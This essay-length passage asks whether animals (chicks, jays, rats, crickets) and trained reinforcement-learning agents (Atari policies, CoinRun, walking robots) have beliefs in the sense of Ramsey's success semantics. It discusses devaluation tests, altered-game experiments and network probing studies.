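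During the tests, photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If the chick ran 5 cm towards the cup, the cup moved 10 cm away, so the gap grew by 5 cm. Walking 5 cm away from the cup closed the gap by the same amount. For another 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could catch it by running towards it for longer than usual. For half of each group, everything the chick could see moved along with the cup.

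Each chick had 10 trials a day for 10 days, with up to a minute per trial to reach the cup. On the last day, Hershberger switched off the motor and gave each chick 10 more trials.

| What moved | Distance moved, compared with the chick | Trials in which the chick reached the cup | The same, with the motor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup only | Half | 99% | 100% |
| Cup and surroundings | Half | 94% | 96% |
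| Cup only | Twice | 35% | 100% |
| Cup and surroundings | Twice | 22% | 97% |

The chicks in the last two rows mostly chased the cup away. Of those whose surroundings moved too, half never managed four successes in a row, even when they started 7.6 cm from the cup. Yet all the groups did well as soon as the cup stood still, so the chicks were hungry enough and could walk well enough to reach it.

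Running towards the cup is useful if and only if it brings the chick closer to the food. By Ramsey's recipe, the chicks believed that it would, and 100 trials were not enough to correct them. Heyes and Dickinson concluded in 1990 that a chick's approach to food is not an intentional action. Hershberger, by contrast, thought that the chick intends to see the cup get larger, and that its legs automatically do whatever normally produces this result. On his account, a chick can choose what to approach but can't choose to approach it by walking away. It has a goal but nothing like a revisable belief about how to reach it.

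Chick No. 3 did much better than the others in the last row. It failed in only 6 of its last 60 trials. It stretched its neck, looked at the wall above the cup, and stepped sideways until a piece of glittery tape on the wall was straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. But if it lowered its head too soon, it saw the cup and chased it away, as the other chicks did. It seems to have found a routine that worked as long as it ignored the food.

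The chicks in the third row got better and then worse. The tape stayed in place for them, marking the spot where chick and cup would meet, and each chick learned to go there and turn round to eat. Later they started turning too early, which sent the cup away again. Some walked slowly away from the cup, pecking at the wall, then spun round and lunged at the cup.

### Whether the tests are fair

In 1995, the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to Heyes and Dickinson's tests. They pointed out that the chicks reached the cup in about 30% of trials (the 22% and 35% in the table average 28.5%), which might be often enough to maintain a belief that approaching food is a way to get it.

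Heyes and Dickinson replied by pointing to the pigeon's cycles of pecking and holding back. The food it got by holding back started it pecking again, so it wasn't pecking merely because it had failed to notice that holding back worked better. This is a good reply about the pigeon, but it doesn't show that the chicks went through the same cycle for the same reason.

In Hershberger's alley, a chick could reach food only by moving away from it, apart from an occasional beakful as the cup moved off. So the 30% of trials that succeeded were mostly evidence against the belief that Allen and Bekoff had in mind. They could have made a stronger case from the chick's home cage, where it could walk up to its food in the usual way. The belief that approaching food works was therefore true for most of the chick's meals, and the chick may not have had enough evidence that the alley was an exception.

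Allen and Bekoff also argued that we can't test a belief in isolation. If an animal doesn't behave as expected, we can always keep attributing the belief to it and change our assumptions about what else it believes or wants. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and said they had never claimed that a single experiment could be decisive. They had already given an example of a test that could mislead. In experiments by Dickinson and Gerard Dawson, hungry rats learned an action that earned sugar solution and were then made thirsty instead. They changed how often they performed the action only if they had previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Someone who assumed that thirst alone would change how much rats value the solution would wrongly conclude that the other rats were acting out of habit. Apparently, rats have to learn by experience what is worth having when they are thirsty.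 This fits Whyte's idea that outcomes an animal has experienced determine what its basic desires are for.

The remaining objection was that the tests ignore how animals evolved and live. In *Cognitive Ethology*, Bekoff and Allen (1997) explain that researchers prefer to study animal behaviour in conditions close to those in which it evolved. They complain that critics who find field evidence unconvincing rarely say what evidence would convince them. Heyes and Dickinson complained that defenders of animal belief never say what would count against it. Even sunflowers turning towards light and mimosa leaves responding to touch can seem to need explaining by belief and desire.

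Heyes and Dickinson's best argument for testing animals in strange environments is that evolution makes behaviour suit an animal's normal surroundings. In those surroundings, an animal that works out what to do and one with a well-adapted reflex will usually do the same thing. We can tell them apart only where actions have unusual consequences.

Strange environments can still make an animal look less capable than it is. A forum post, *Woods new preprint on object permanence*, describes experiments on chicks in virtual reality. Eight chicks spent four days seeing one virtual object that was never hidden. When the object later went behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near the correct screen. In the main experiment, chicks saw thousands of cases in which hidden objects did not stay where they should, and none in which they did, but they still acted as if hidden objects stay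 put. These chicks seem to represent where an unseen object is, but they can't learn that these representations are unreliable in their world. So a chick that fails to learn that it must walk away from a cup may still represent something about the cup.

Allen thinks it is a mistake to insist on a definition before comparing many kinds of animal. Chemists used colour, density and hardness to identify gold before anyone knew about atomic structure. If they had treated these properties as a definition, they would have answered by definition some questions that later needed evidence. Heyes and Dickinson's tests can be useful in the same provisional way. Rats pass them when they have had little practice and the pigeon's pecking fails them, and any later theory has to explain this difference.

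### Jays that remember what they buried

Heyes and Dickinson test for beliefs about what an action causes. Bermúdez's theory also covers beliefs about how things are, such as a squirrel's belief that a nut is buried by the oak. Nicola Clayton and Dickinson studied a very similar case in scrub jays, which bury food and dig it up later.

In an experiment published in 1998, jays buried peanuts in one part of a sand-filled tray and wax worms in another, 120 hours apart. They could search the tray four hours after burying the second food. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but worms rot and peanuts don't. When the worms had been buried for 4 hours, the jays looked for worms. When the worms had been buried for 124 hours, jays that had previously found rotten worms looked for peanuts instead. Jays in another group, which had always found fresh worms because the experimenters secretly replaced the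 old ones, still looked for worms after 124 hours. For the tests, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the jays couldn't find the food by smell.

The following year, Clayton and Dickinson changed what the jays wanted. They let the birds bury two foods in different places, then let them eat as much of one food as they liked. The jays searched mainly where they had buried the other food.

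Clayton, Yu and Dickinson reported in 2003 that jays could also use information they received after burying their food. After burying crickets and peanuts, the birds discovered that crickets spoiled sooner than they had learned. The jays then became more likely to search for peanuts. This is hard to explain as a habit, since burying the food can't have strengthened a response to information the jays did not yet have.

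Searching the worm side is useful if and only if there are worms there and they are worth eating. We could say from a single search only that the jay believes both things together. But the jay's searches change when it learns that worms have rotted, and again when it has eaten its fill of one food. The only thing all the successful searches depend on is which food the jay buried where. We used the same method for the farmer's belief about mushrooms.

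Later work has cast doubt on how sophisticated the jays' memory is, but not on whether they have one. In 2023, Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner described a computer model that reproduced the results of 28 experiments on food-storing birds. The model learned by association and reward, and could not relive the past or imagine the future. But it remembered what it had stored, where and when, and had levels of hunger that affected its searches. These are what Whyte's theory requires. The model therefore weakens the case that jays mentally travel back in time, but barely affects the case that they have beliefs.

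### Thirsty crickets

In 2019, Makoto Mizunami and colleagues tested crickets much as Adams had tested rats. They taught thirsty crickets that a certain odour signalled water, giving some the minimum training and others much more. They then let the crickets drink until they wanted no more. The crickets with little training no longer responded to the odour, but those with extended training still did. Both groups were full of water, so fullness had not simply made the crickets sluggish or unable to smell.

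Even in an insect, then, a learned response can depend at first on what the animal wants and later become automatic. But this experiment tested only half of what Heyes and Dickinson require. The odour predicted water whatever the cricket did, so the cricket didn't need to learn that its own actions would produce water. The experiment also used only one odour and one reward, so we can't tell a belief that there is water near the odour from an urge triggered by thirst.

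### What behaviour cannot exclude

A rat could pass the devaluation test without any belief about its own actions. If the lever reminds it of a food it has come to dislike, it may avoid the lever and so press less. In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues ruled this out for one kind of action. Their rats pushed a pole to one side for one food and to the other side for another. When one food lost its appeal, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had earned it. Both directions involved the same pole in the same place, so avoiding the pole could not explain why the rats preferred one direction.

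Explanations by association are harder to rule out. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001) contrasts two accounts of a rat that presses a lever for sugar solution. On the first, the rat associates pressing with getting sugar, and presses because it likes sugar. On the second, the rat has the purpose of getting sugar, and pressing is what it should do to get it. But both accounts predict that the rat will press less if it stops liking sugar. The philosopher Buckner reports that critics have called the division between association and cognition "oversimplified". Which account is right may not matter much for success semantics. If the association combines with whatever the rat wants, it leads to success only when pressing produces sugar, so it has the truth condition that a belief would have.

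Butterfill concludes that an action can have a purpose even if the agent has no idea why it is a reasonable thing to do. People sometimes run for a departing bus without considering whether they hope to catch it or to be seen by the driver. He thinks that rats, dogs and infants act for purposes but show no sign of reflecting on their reasons. The experiments on rats and jays give no evidence of such reflection, and success semantics doesn't require it.

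Failing a test doesn't rule out belief either. Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal's mental states could affect its behaviour without any practical reasoning, and mentioned the "cognitive map" that a bee may use to find its way. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that this was possible, but asked how we could know that the map was about anything for the bee unless it led the bee to act in ways that made sense given what was on the map. This is a fair demand for evidence, but a bee that fails to meet it could still have a map.

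We also can't tell from behaviour how many states produce it. A jay might use one memory of where it put the worms in all its searches, or it might have separate tendencies to search here when hungry for worms and there when full of them. The 2003 experiment makes the second possibility less likely, because the jays adjusted to what they learned after burying the food. To rule it out, someone would have to alter the memory in a jay's brain and check that all the searches that depend on it changed accordingly.

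## Behavioural tests of game-playing policies and robot controllers

An experimenter can make a rat stop wanting a food without changing what it believes about the lever. We can't do this with the Pong policy, which receives only pictures after training. If the aim changed to losing points, the network would receive no signal of the change and would play as before. This doesn't show that it has no beliefs, because a creature that had beliefs but could never stop wanting to win would also play as before. But without a desire that we can vary, we can't make the comparison that Whyte's formula requires.

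Some programs, known as belief-desire-intention agents, do store their desires separately. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys attempts to add machine learning to them and finds only a few that learn the agent's desires from data, an area it calls "vastly underexplored".

Researchers have mostly tested a policy by training it, freezing its weights, changing something in the game environment and measuring how well it scores. When a policy fails, we have to work out whether it had a false belief, a belief about something else or no belief, and the answer often depends on what we think its goal was.

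### Devaluing a reward for a machine

Suppose that pressing a lever opens a box containing a pellet worth 1, while waiting is worth 0.5. A trained program therefore presses the lever. The pellet's value then drops to 0.

A model-free program's stored value for pressing is still 1. If each unrewarded press reduces the current value by a tenth, the program presses seven more times before the value falls below 0.5. A model-based program calculates the value of pressing from its model, in which pressing opens the box, the box contains a pellet and a pellet is worth 0. The result is 0, so the program waits at once.

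A third kind of program uses a successor representation, which stores the outcomes each action eventually leads to separately from their values. It also passes the devaluation test, because it multiplies its stored prediction that pressing the lever leads to a pellet by the pellet's new value. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that earlier devaluation experiments changed only the reward, so their results fit this kind of learner as well as a model-based one. We can tell the two apart by leaving the pellet's value at 1 and letting the program discover, away from the lever, that the box is now empty.

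| Value of pressing | Pellet now worth 0 | Box now empty |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 1 | 1 |
| Successor representation | 0 | 1 |
| Model-based | 0 | 0 |

The program with the successor representation fails the second test because it never stored the step from lever to box. But there is a good case that it has a belief by Whyte's formula. The program combines its stored prediction with whatever pellets are worth, and the resulting action succeeds only if pressing produces a pellet. When the box is empty, the prediction is false and the program acts on it anyway. The model-free program also presses, but its stored value of 1 combines how likely a pellet is with how good pellets are, and nothing in the program separates the two.

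### Rearranging Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) compared a model-free method called A3C with a program called a Schema Network. A Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and plans backwards from a reward to the moves that would produce it. Both programs trained on ordinary layouts and then played altered versions without further training.

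| Change to the game | A3C, pictures only | A3C, with objects labelled | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 in the standard game. A3C has no such figure, so we can't tell how much of its ability it lost. A3C also had only 200,000 frames of training, a thousandth of what later Atari policies received.

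Moving the paddle left is useful if and only if the ball will come down on the left. Raising the paddle by a few pixels hardly affects this condition, so a policy that tracked where the ball would land should still have played well. A3C is better described as having a set of reflexes that suited one layout than as having false beliefs about where the ball would land, because no consistent mistake of that kind explains its scores.

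In a further test, six colours of brick earned a point and two colours lost one. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side. Aiming at that side is useful if and only if the good bricks are there. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, against 1.6 for A3C with labelled objects and −3.8 for A3C with pictures only. Scores varied by several points from game to game, so this is weaker evidence than the table. But the Schema Network tended to aim at the good side, while A3C showed no preference. If A3C had learned which colours earned a point, it couldn't use that knowledge to aim.

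The Schema Network comes closer to what Whyte's theory requires. Its rules about how balls bounce don't depend on which reward it is pursuing, so it can use the same rules to reach one brick or avoid another. It had a considerable advantage, though, because it didn't have to find the objects in the picture.

### Pong policies that watch the opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built game-playing programs whose decisions people can read. Each program lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses a move with a decision tree. When they read the tree for Pong, they found that the program moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

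This works because the computer opponent always follows the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that policies trained against such an opponent use its paddle as a cue, and judged them unsuitable for playing against people.

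Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, without changing how it played. Their readable programs and ordinary networks both fell to the level of random play. The maps that researchers use to show which parts of the picture affect a network's choice had not indicated that this would happen, since they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the policy. A network trained by Q-learning went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, although the change should make the game easier.

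By Ramsey's recipe, the policy's belief is about where the ball will arrive, even though the policy relies on the opponent's paddle, as the chicken relies on stripes. When the opponent stands still, the policy therefore has a false belief about the ball. If we accept success semantics and think the policy has a belief at all, we should prefer this description to saying that it has a true belief about where the opponent's paddle is. Actions based on that belief would fail even though it was true, so its truth would be unrelated to success.

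Making the opponent invisible removes the information the policy relied on, so the policy is better described as having no belief about the ball than as having a false one.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The new programs did about as well in the original game (17.5 points, compared with 17.2 when the opponent was on the list) and could also play when the opponent was invisible. By Ramsey's recipe, the programs with and without the opponent on the list have the same belief, since the same condition makes their moves useful. The altered games show what a policy uses to track the ball, which matters if, like Sterelny, we think a belief needs more than one cue. But they don't give the policy a second desire, which would be needed to distinguish a belief from an urge to move up.

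### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml and colleagues altered 17 Atari games in this way, mostly to make them simpler. The table gives typical scores, before and after some of the changes, for agents trained with two widely used methods, PPO and IMPALA.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: bricks turn red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
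| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Repainting the ball red doesn't change where it will land, so the success condition for moving the paddle stays the same. But the PPO policy receives greyscale images, and the red ball probably has a brightness that it never had in training, so the policy may fail to detect it. A person who loses sight of a ball against the sun has no up-to-date belief about where it is, but could have had one a moment earlier. Similarly, the collapse in Breakout suggests that the policy has no belief about the red ball, but doesn't tell us much about whether it has beliefs in the ordinary game. The collapse is also evidence that the policy lacks the kind of constancy that Burge requires.

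Kangaroo raises the problem of desire again. The player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. According to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, so policies tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Staying there is useful if and only if monkeys will keep coming. With the monkeys gone, the kangaroo could climb safely, but the policies scored nothing. We can't tell from the scores whether a policy wants points or wants to punch monkeys. If it wants points, it seems to have a false belief about how to get them, but if it wants to punch monkeys, it needn't have a false belief, because it just has nothing left to do.

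To check that the altered games were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people and gave each of them one game. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. This is good evidence that increased difficulty did not cause the policies' failures. It is weaker evidence about how well people adapt compared with policies, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes, while the policies' weights were frozen.

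Some policies failed more than others. IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average across the altered games, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 that people also played. Programs given a list of objects instead of pixels coped with new colours, as expected, but most still did badly when the rules of movement changed. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a newer set of editable Atari games, still describes generalisation as a central challenge and states that policies can earn high scores in a fixed game but fail after small changes.

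### Running past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a policy can play well and still miss the reward. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The policies still avoided the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

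Running right is a good way to get the coin if and only if the coin is further to the right. So if the policy wants the coin, it must believe the coin is still ahead even as it runs past it in plain view. If it wants to reach the right-hand end, its beliefs about where to jump are true and it needn't have any belief about the coin. The second description is better because it explains the skilful jumping as well as the missed coin. *CoinRun* (2023) also found no sign of interest in the coin. It reports that a policy trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.1% of levels, against 55.5% for a simple baseline, and suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters.

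This is a problem for using Whyte's account of basic desires, which relies on reinforcement, to supply the missing desire. On his account, the policy should want the coin, because only the coin brought reward. But training strengthened whatever led to the coin, and running right always did. If two outcomes always came together in training, reinforcement alone doesn't determine which one a policy will pursue.

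We might look for the policy's desire in the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was high near the end of a level whether or not there was a coin. They also made it possible for the policy to run through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy ran through the wall all 114 times. If the critic's estimates were the policy's desires, the policy should have stopped at the wall.

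Langosco and colleagues also tested a way of deciding whether a policy pursues any goal. They compared how probable its path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following a fixed rule. In a small grid, the calculated probability that a policy was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for one that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started from a new square. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires a list of possible goals in advance.

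More varied training can change what a policy pursues. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, policies missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the policy to seek them throughout the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training may not use rare levels well. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in 10,000, and collecting it is worth 1. A policy that always misses it there loses 0.0001 on average, so training for the best average score does little to correct it. But on that level, the policy scores 1 less than the best possible policy. This shortfall is called regret, and a method designed to reduce the largest regret will concentrate on those levels. In grid worlds, policies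 trained by current methods of this kind were more likely to pursue the intended goal than policies trained for the best average score, although the methods didn't always find the best policy.

### Robots that change how they walk

A robot's body can change while it is working, and its controller may have to detect the change from the results of its movements. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a policy that controls many kinds of walking robot and remembers a long stretch of its recent experience. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it walked on the other three legs. When they locked the wheels of a robot that had been rolling, it started to walk. The policy also adjusted to extra loads and to stilts, usually within seconds. After the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, which had never happened in training, the policy took tens of seconds to learn to walk on what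 remained. The policy's weights stayed fixed throughout, so whatever it learned about the robot's body must have been in its memory.

Walking on three legs is useful if and only if the fourth isn't working properly. By Ramsey's recipe, the robot therefore believes that its knee is locked. This is a better candidate for a belief than anything in the altered Atari games, because the robot acquires it from evidence and it replaces an earlier state that had become false. We could check further by unlocking the knee. If the robot limped for a few more steps and then walked normally, it would have acted on a false belief and corrected it.

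Much simpler controllers also adapt. *Terrain characterization and locomotion adaptation in a small-scale lizard-inspired robot* (2026) describes a robot that bends its body as it walks. The best timing between body and leg movements depends on the ground. When the robot walked from a flat floor into a bed of wooden beads up to 40 mm deep, feedback changed the timing over 25 steps. A robot with its timing fixed for one surface was about 30% slower on the other than the adaptive robot. The new timing is useful if and only if the robot is in deep beads, but we can explain the whole performance by saying that feedback adjusts one number, as Bennett would say of a thermostat.

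*CART* (2026) describes a controller that uses both the look of the ground and the forces on the robot's body, since ground can look different from how it feels. In one trial, a robot crossed slushy snow on grass. Treading carefully is useful if and only if the ground is slippery, however it looks. If the controller can detect from the robot's footing that the camera image was misleading, it has something like the ability that Allen looks for when he asks whether a creature can tell that its senses are wrong.

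These robots' desires still vary too little. Engineers usually give walking controllers a desired speed and direction, much like setting a thermostat. The same information about a locked knee can therefore help a robot go forwards or turn, but it doesn't help with anything except walking. We would have better evidence that one state was serving different desires if a robot with a locked knee also stopped offering to carry loads upstairs, or went to a workshop for repairs.

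### Changing the goal and keeping the policy

We expect a model-based agent to pass the devaluation test, and some early designs could do so easily. *Multi-task learning with deep model based reinforcement learning* (2016) describes an agent with one network that predicts what will happen and another that estimates the value of that outcome. Engineers would need to change only the second network to give the agent a new task.

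Many recent agents that learn a model use it to train their policy. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that such an agent can train its policy entirely on imagined games, which the model generates by predicting one step after another. The agent therefore needs much less practice in the real game. But if the trained policy acts without consulting the model, changing the value of an outcome won't affect it until it has trained again. The agent therefore doesn't pass the devaluation test at once, even though it can retrain without playing any more real games.

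The models can also be poor. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) took five agents that play Pong well and ran their world models for 512 steps. The ball vanished in one model, the player's paddle vanished in another, and the ball reversed direction for no reason in a third. New policies trained only inside the frozen models played worse than the original agents. The results come from one training run per agent, so another run might produce different errors. But they suggest that a model can leave out the ball much of the time and still help to train a good Pong player. The theorem about agents with many goals doesn't rule this out, because these agents had only one goal.

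*Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) notes that something like model-based planning sometimes emerges in networks trained by model-free methods, so we can't tell whether a policy has beliefs just from the kind of training it had.

A goal-conditioned policy would allow a better test. Suppose a Pong policy can be given the goal of either returning the ball or letting it through, and engineers freeze the opponent's paddle at the top of the screen. If the policy still relies on that paddle's position, it should move up when its goal is to return the ball and stay down when its goal is to let it through. If the ball is coming in low, both responses would be wrong, and a single false belief that the ball is high would explain both.

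Two separate reflexes could produce the same pair of errors if both relied on the opponent's paddle. To test whether the errors come from separate reflexes or a shared state, engineers could retrain the policy only on returning the ball, against an opponent that moves at random. If the policy then also stopped making errors when its goal was to let the ball through, the two actions would probably depend on a shared state. If it kept making those errors, there would be little reason to think it has a single belief about the ball.

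## Decoding the environment's state from inside trained agents

Altering a game can suggest that two of a policy's actions come from a single internal state, but it doesn't show us that state. We have no easy way to look for such a state in a jay, but we can read every number in a policy's network. Researchers search these numbers with a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify one fact about the environment from the network's activity.

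### How to train and score a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a Pong policy's network contains the height of the ball. We freeze the weights and let the policy play. At every frame we record the activity of one layer, a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, and copy the ball's true height from the console's memory. A linear probe predicts the height as a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

We adjust the probe's weights until its predictions fit the recorded heights, then test it on new frames. The policy's network stays fixed.

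For a quantity such as height, the usual score is R², which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average height ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. For facts that fall into categories, researchers report accuracy or F1, which also has a maximum of 1 and falls when the probe assigns a category to cases that don't belong to it or misses cases that do.

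These scores mean little without controls. If the ball is off the screen in 70% of frames, a probe that always predicts "off the screen" is right 70% of the time. Researchers therefore compare the probe with a majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer. They also probe an untrained network with random weights. Such a network can preserve much of the information in the image, so a good score may not depend on anything the policy learned. And because successive frames are nearly identical, a probe can do well on new frames from a game in its training data just by memorising that game. Testing the probe on whole episodes excluded from its training data is safer.

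### Labels from an Atari console's memory

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, made such tests possible for 22 Atari games. They used annotated source code to find which bytes of memory held positions, scores, lives and so on, and labelled 308 variables in all. Their main aim was to compare ways of training networks on pictures without any reward. In an appendix, though, they also probed policies trained by reward, using PPO, for 50 million frames. These are some of the F1 scores:

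| Game | Majority class | Untrained network | Trained policy | Policy's average game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 21 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 580 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | −4.3 |
| Mean of all 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | |

The trained policies scored below the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games and above it only in Tennis. The pictures contained the information, since a network trained directly on the labels averaged 0.78.

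The Pong policy won every point, while the Tennis policy, which had by far the best probe score, lost more points than it won. In these two games, then, the probes didn't measure what winning required, so the probe results don't show that these policies hardly represent their games.

One likely reason is that the probes had to predict the exact value of a byte, out of 256 possibilities, so an error of one pixel counted as much as an error of a hundred. To return the ball, a policy needs only information about whether the ball will arrive above or below the paddle. Ramsey's recipe assigns this same content, but nobody probed for it. In these policies, a single linear layer turns the features that the probes read into a choice of move, so those features must have contained enough information to choose good moves, in a form that a linear probe could read. Anand and colleagues called the results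 preliminary and said they needed thorough investigation with other policies and models.

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that earlier studies had not connected such probe scores to good play. They probed instead for whether a frame brings a reward and which move an expert would make. Across nine Atari games, networks that did better on these probes, especially the one for reward, led to better play when policies were trained on top of them. This helps engineers choose a network with little compute. But decoding the expert's move from a network doesn't show whether the network encodes a belief or a command to move.

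### Sliding puzzles

A later study, *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025), did find a connection between how well policies play and how well probes can decode the game's state. The researchers trained policies on the puzzle in which a player slides eight tiles around a three-by-three grid to restore a picture. They kept the rules the same but varied how many pictures each policy saw in training. They then froze the part of the network that processes the picture and probed it for each tile's position.

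The table shows results for SAC, a standard method, and for two variants. The SPR variant also trains the network to predict its own later activity, and the VAE variant also trains it to reconstruct the picture.

| Method and number of pictures | Probe accuracy | Millions of steps to reach 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, 1 picture | 100% | 0.33 |
| SAC, 5 pictures | 97.6% | 0.91 |
| SAC with SPR, 5 pictures | 94.3% | 3.68 |
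| SAC with VAE, 5 pictures | 78.2% | 5.30 |
| SAC with SPR, 10 pictures | 75.5% | 10 (the limit) |

Across all methods and numbers of pictures, the correlation between probe accuracy and the number of steps was −0.81, so policies with more readable networks tended to learn faster. Part of this correlation probably comes from the number of pictures, since adding pictures makes the puzzle harder to learn and the tiles harder to read. But the number of pictures can't explain why the three methods trained on five pictures rank in the same order on both measures.

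All the policies tested on new pictures failed almost completely. On Ramsey's account, sliding a tile is useful if and only if the tiles are in a certain arrangement, whatever the picture. A policy trained on five pictures seems to have something that tracks the arrangement only in those five, much as a policy that plays Breakout well can lose track of the ball if it turns red.

### Learned simulators

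Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two simulators that generate games of Breakout and Pong for agents to practise on. IRIS encodes each picture as 16 symbols and predicts the next ones, while DIAMOND starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. The table gives the linear probes' R² for Breakout at the best-performing layer.

| What the probe read | Ball, left to right | Ball, up and down | Paddle |
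|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained simulator | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

The paddle shows why the raw pixels are a useful control. Its position can be read almost perfectly from both simulators, but also from the pixels themselves, so this is no evidence that the simulators learned anything about paddles in training. The scores for the ball are better evidence. In Pong, which has no bricks to complicate the task, they rose to 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

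I am less sure about the size of the gap between the trained simulators and the controls. The raw pixels must contain the ball's position, because anyone can see it there, yet the probe did worse than guessing the average. The probe also scored −1.14 for the paddle on an untrained simulator, although untrained networks kept a good deal of information in the Atari tests. Scores this far below zero suggest that the probes overfitted their training frames, which can happen even when the information is present.

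A simulator also only predicts, and the policy trained inside it may not use it during play. These probes read the ball's position from frames the simulator had just received, which is much easier than keeping track of the ball without new frames. The Pong simulators that lost the ball when they ran for 512 steps could still have done well on such a test.

### Memory and the belief state

Memory is a better place to look for beliefs, because a policy sometimes has to act on facts it can no longer observe. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied this in a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a signal showing whether the treasure will be up or down at the far end. It then has to walk along a 50-step corridor and turn toward the treasure at the junction.

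The researchers used Q-learning to train networks with memory, and separately calculated the engineers' belief state about the positions of the agent and the treasure. They then estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and this belief state, which is the number of bits we could learn about the belief state by reading the memory. Mutual information can pick up complicated encodings that a linear probe would miss, although their method gives only a lower bound on it.

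The maze has 102 states in which the agent still has to act, so the memory could contain at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits of information about the state. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. In five versions of the maze and of a mountain-climbing task, networks whose memories contained more information about the belief state tended to earn higher rewards, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.82.

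This is good evidence that training to earn reward can produce something like the engineers' belief state, even when the networks aren't given the formula for it. It is weaker evidence about how the networks use the information. The 102 states are 51 positions with two possible places for the treasure, so position accounts for 5.67 bits and the treasure's location for one. A memory that recorded the agent's position perfectly and nothing about the treasure would pass the 5-bit mark, but the agent would still turn the wrong way half the time. The best move anywhere in the corridor is to keep going, so the agent's position within it doesn't affect what the agent should do. The networks may well track position because they learn to estimate future reward, which depends on the distance to the treasure.

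Lambrechts and colleagues also added quantities that drifted at random and had nothing to do with the treasure. During training, the information about these quantities in the networks' memories decreased but never reached zero. With four such quantities, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to record about them.

### Blind agents that carry a map

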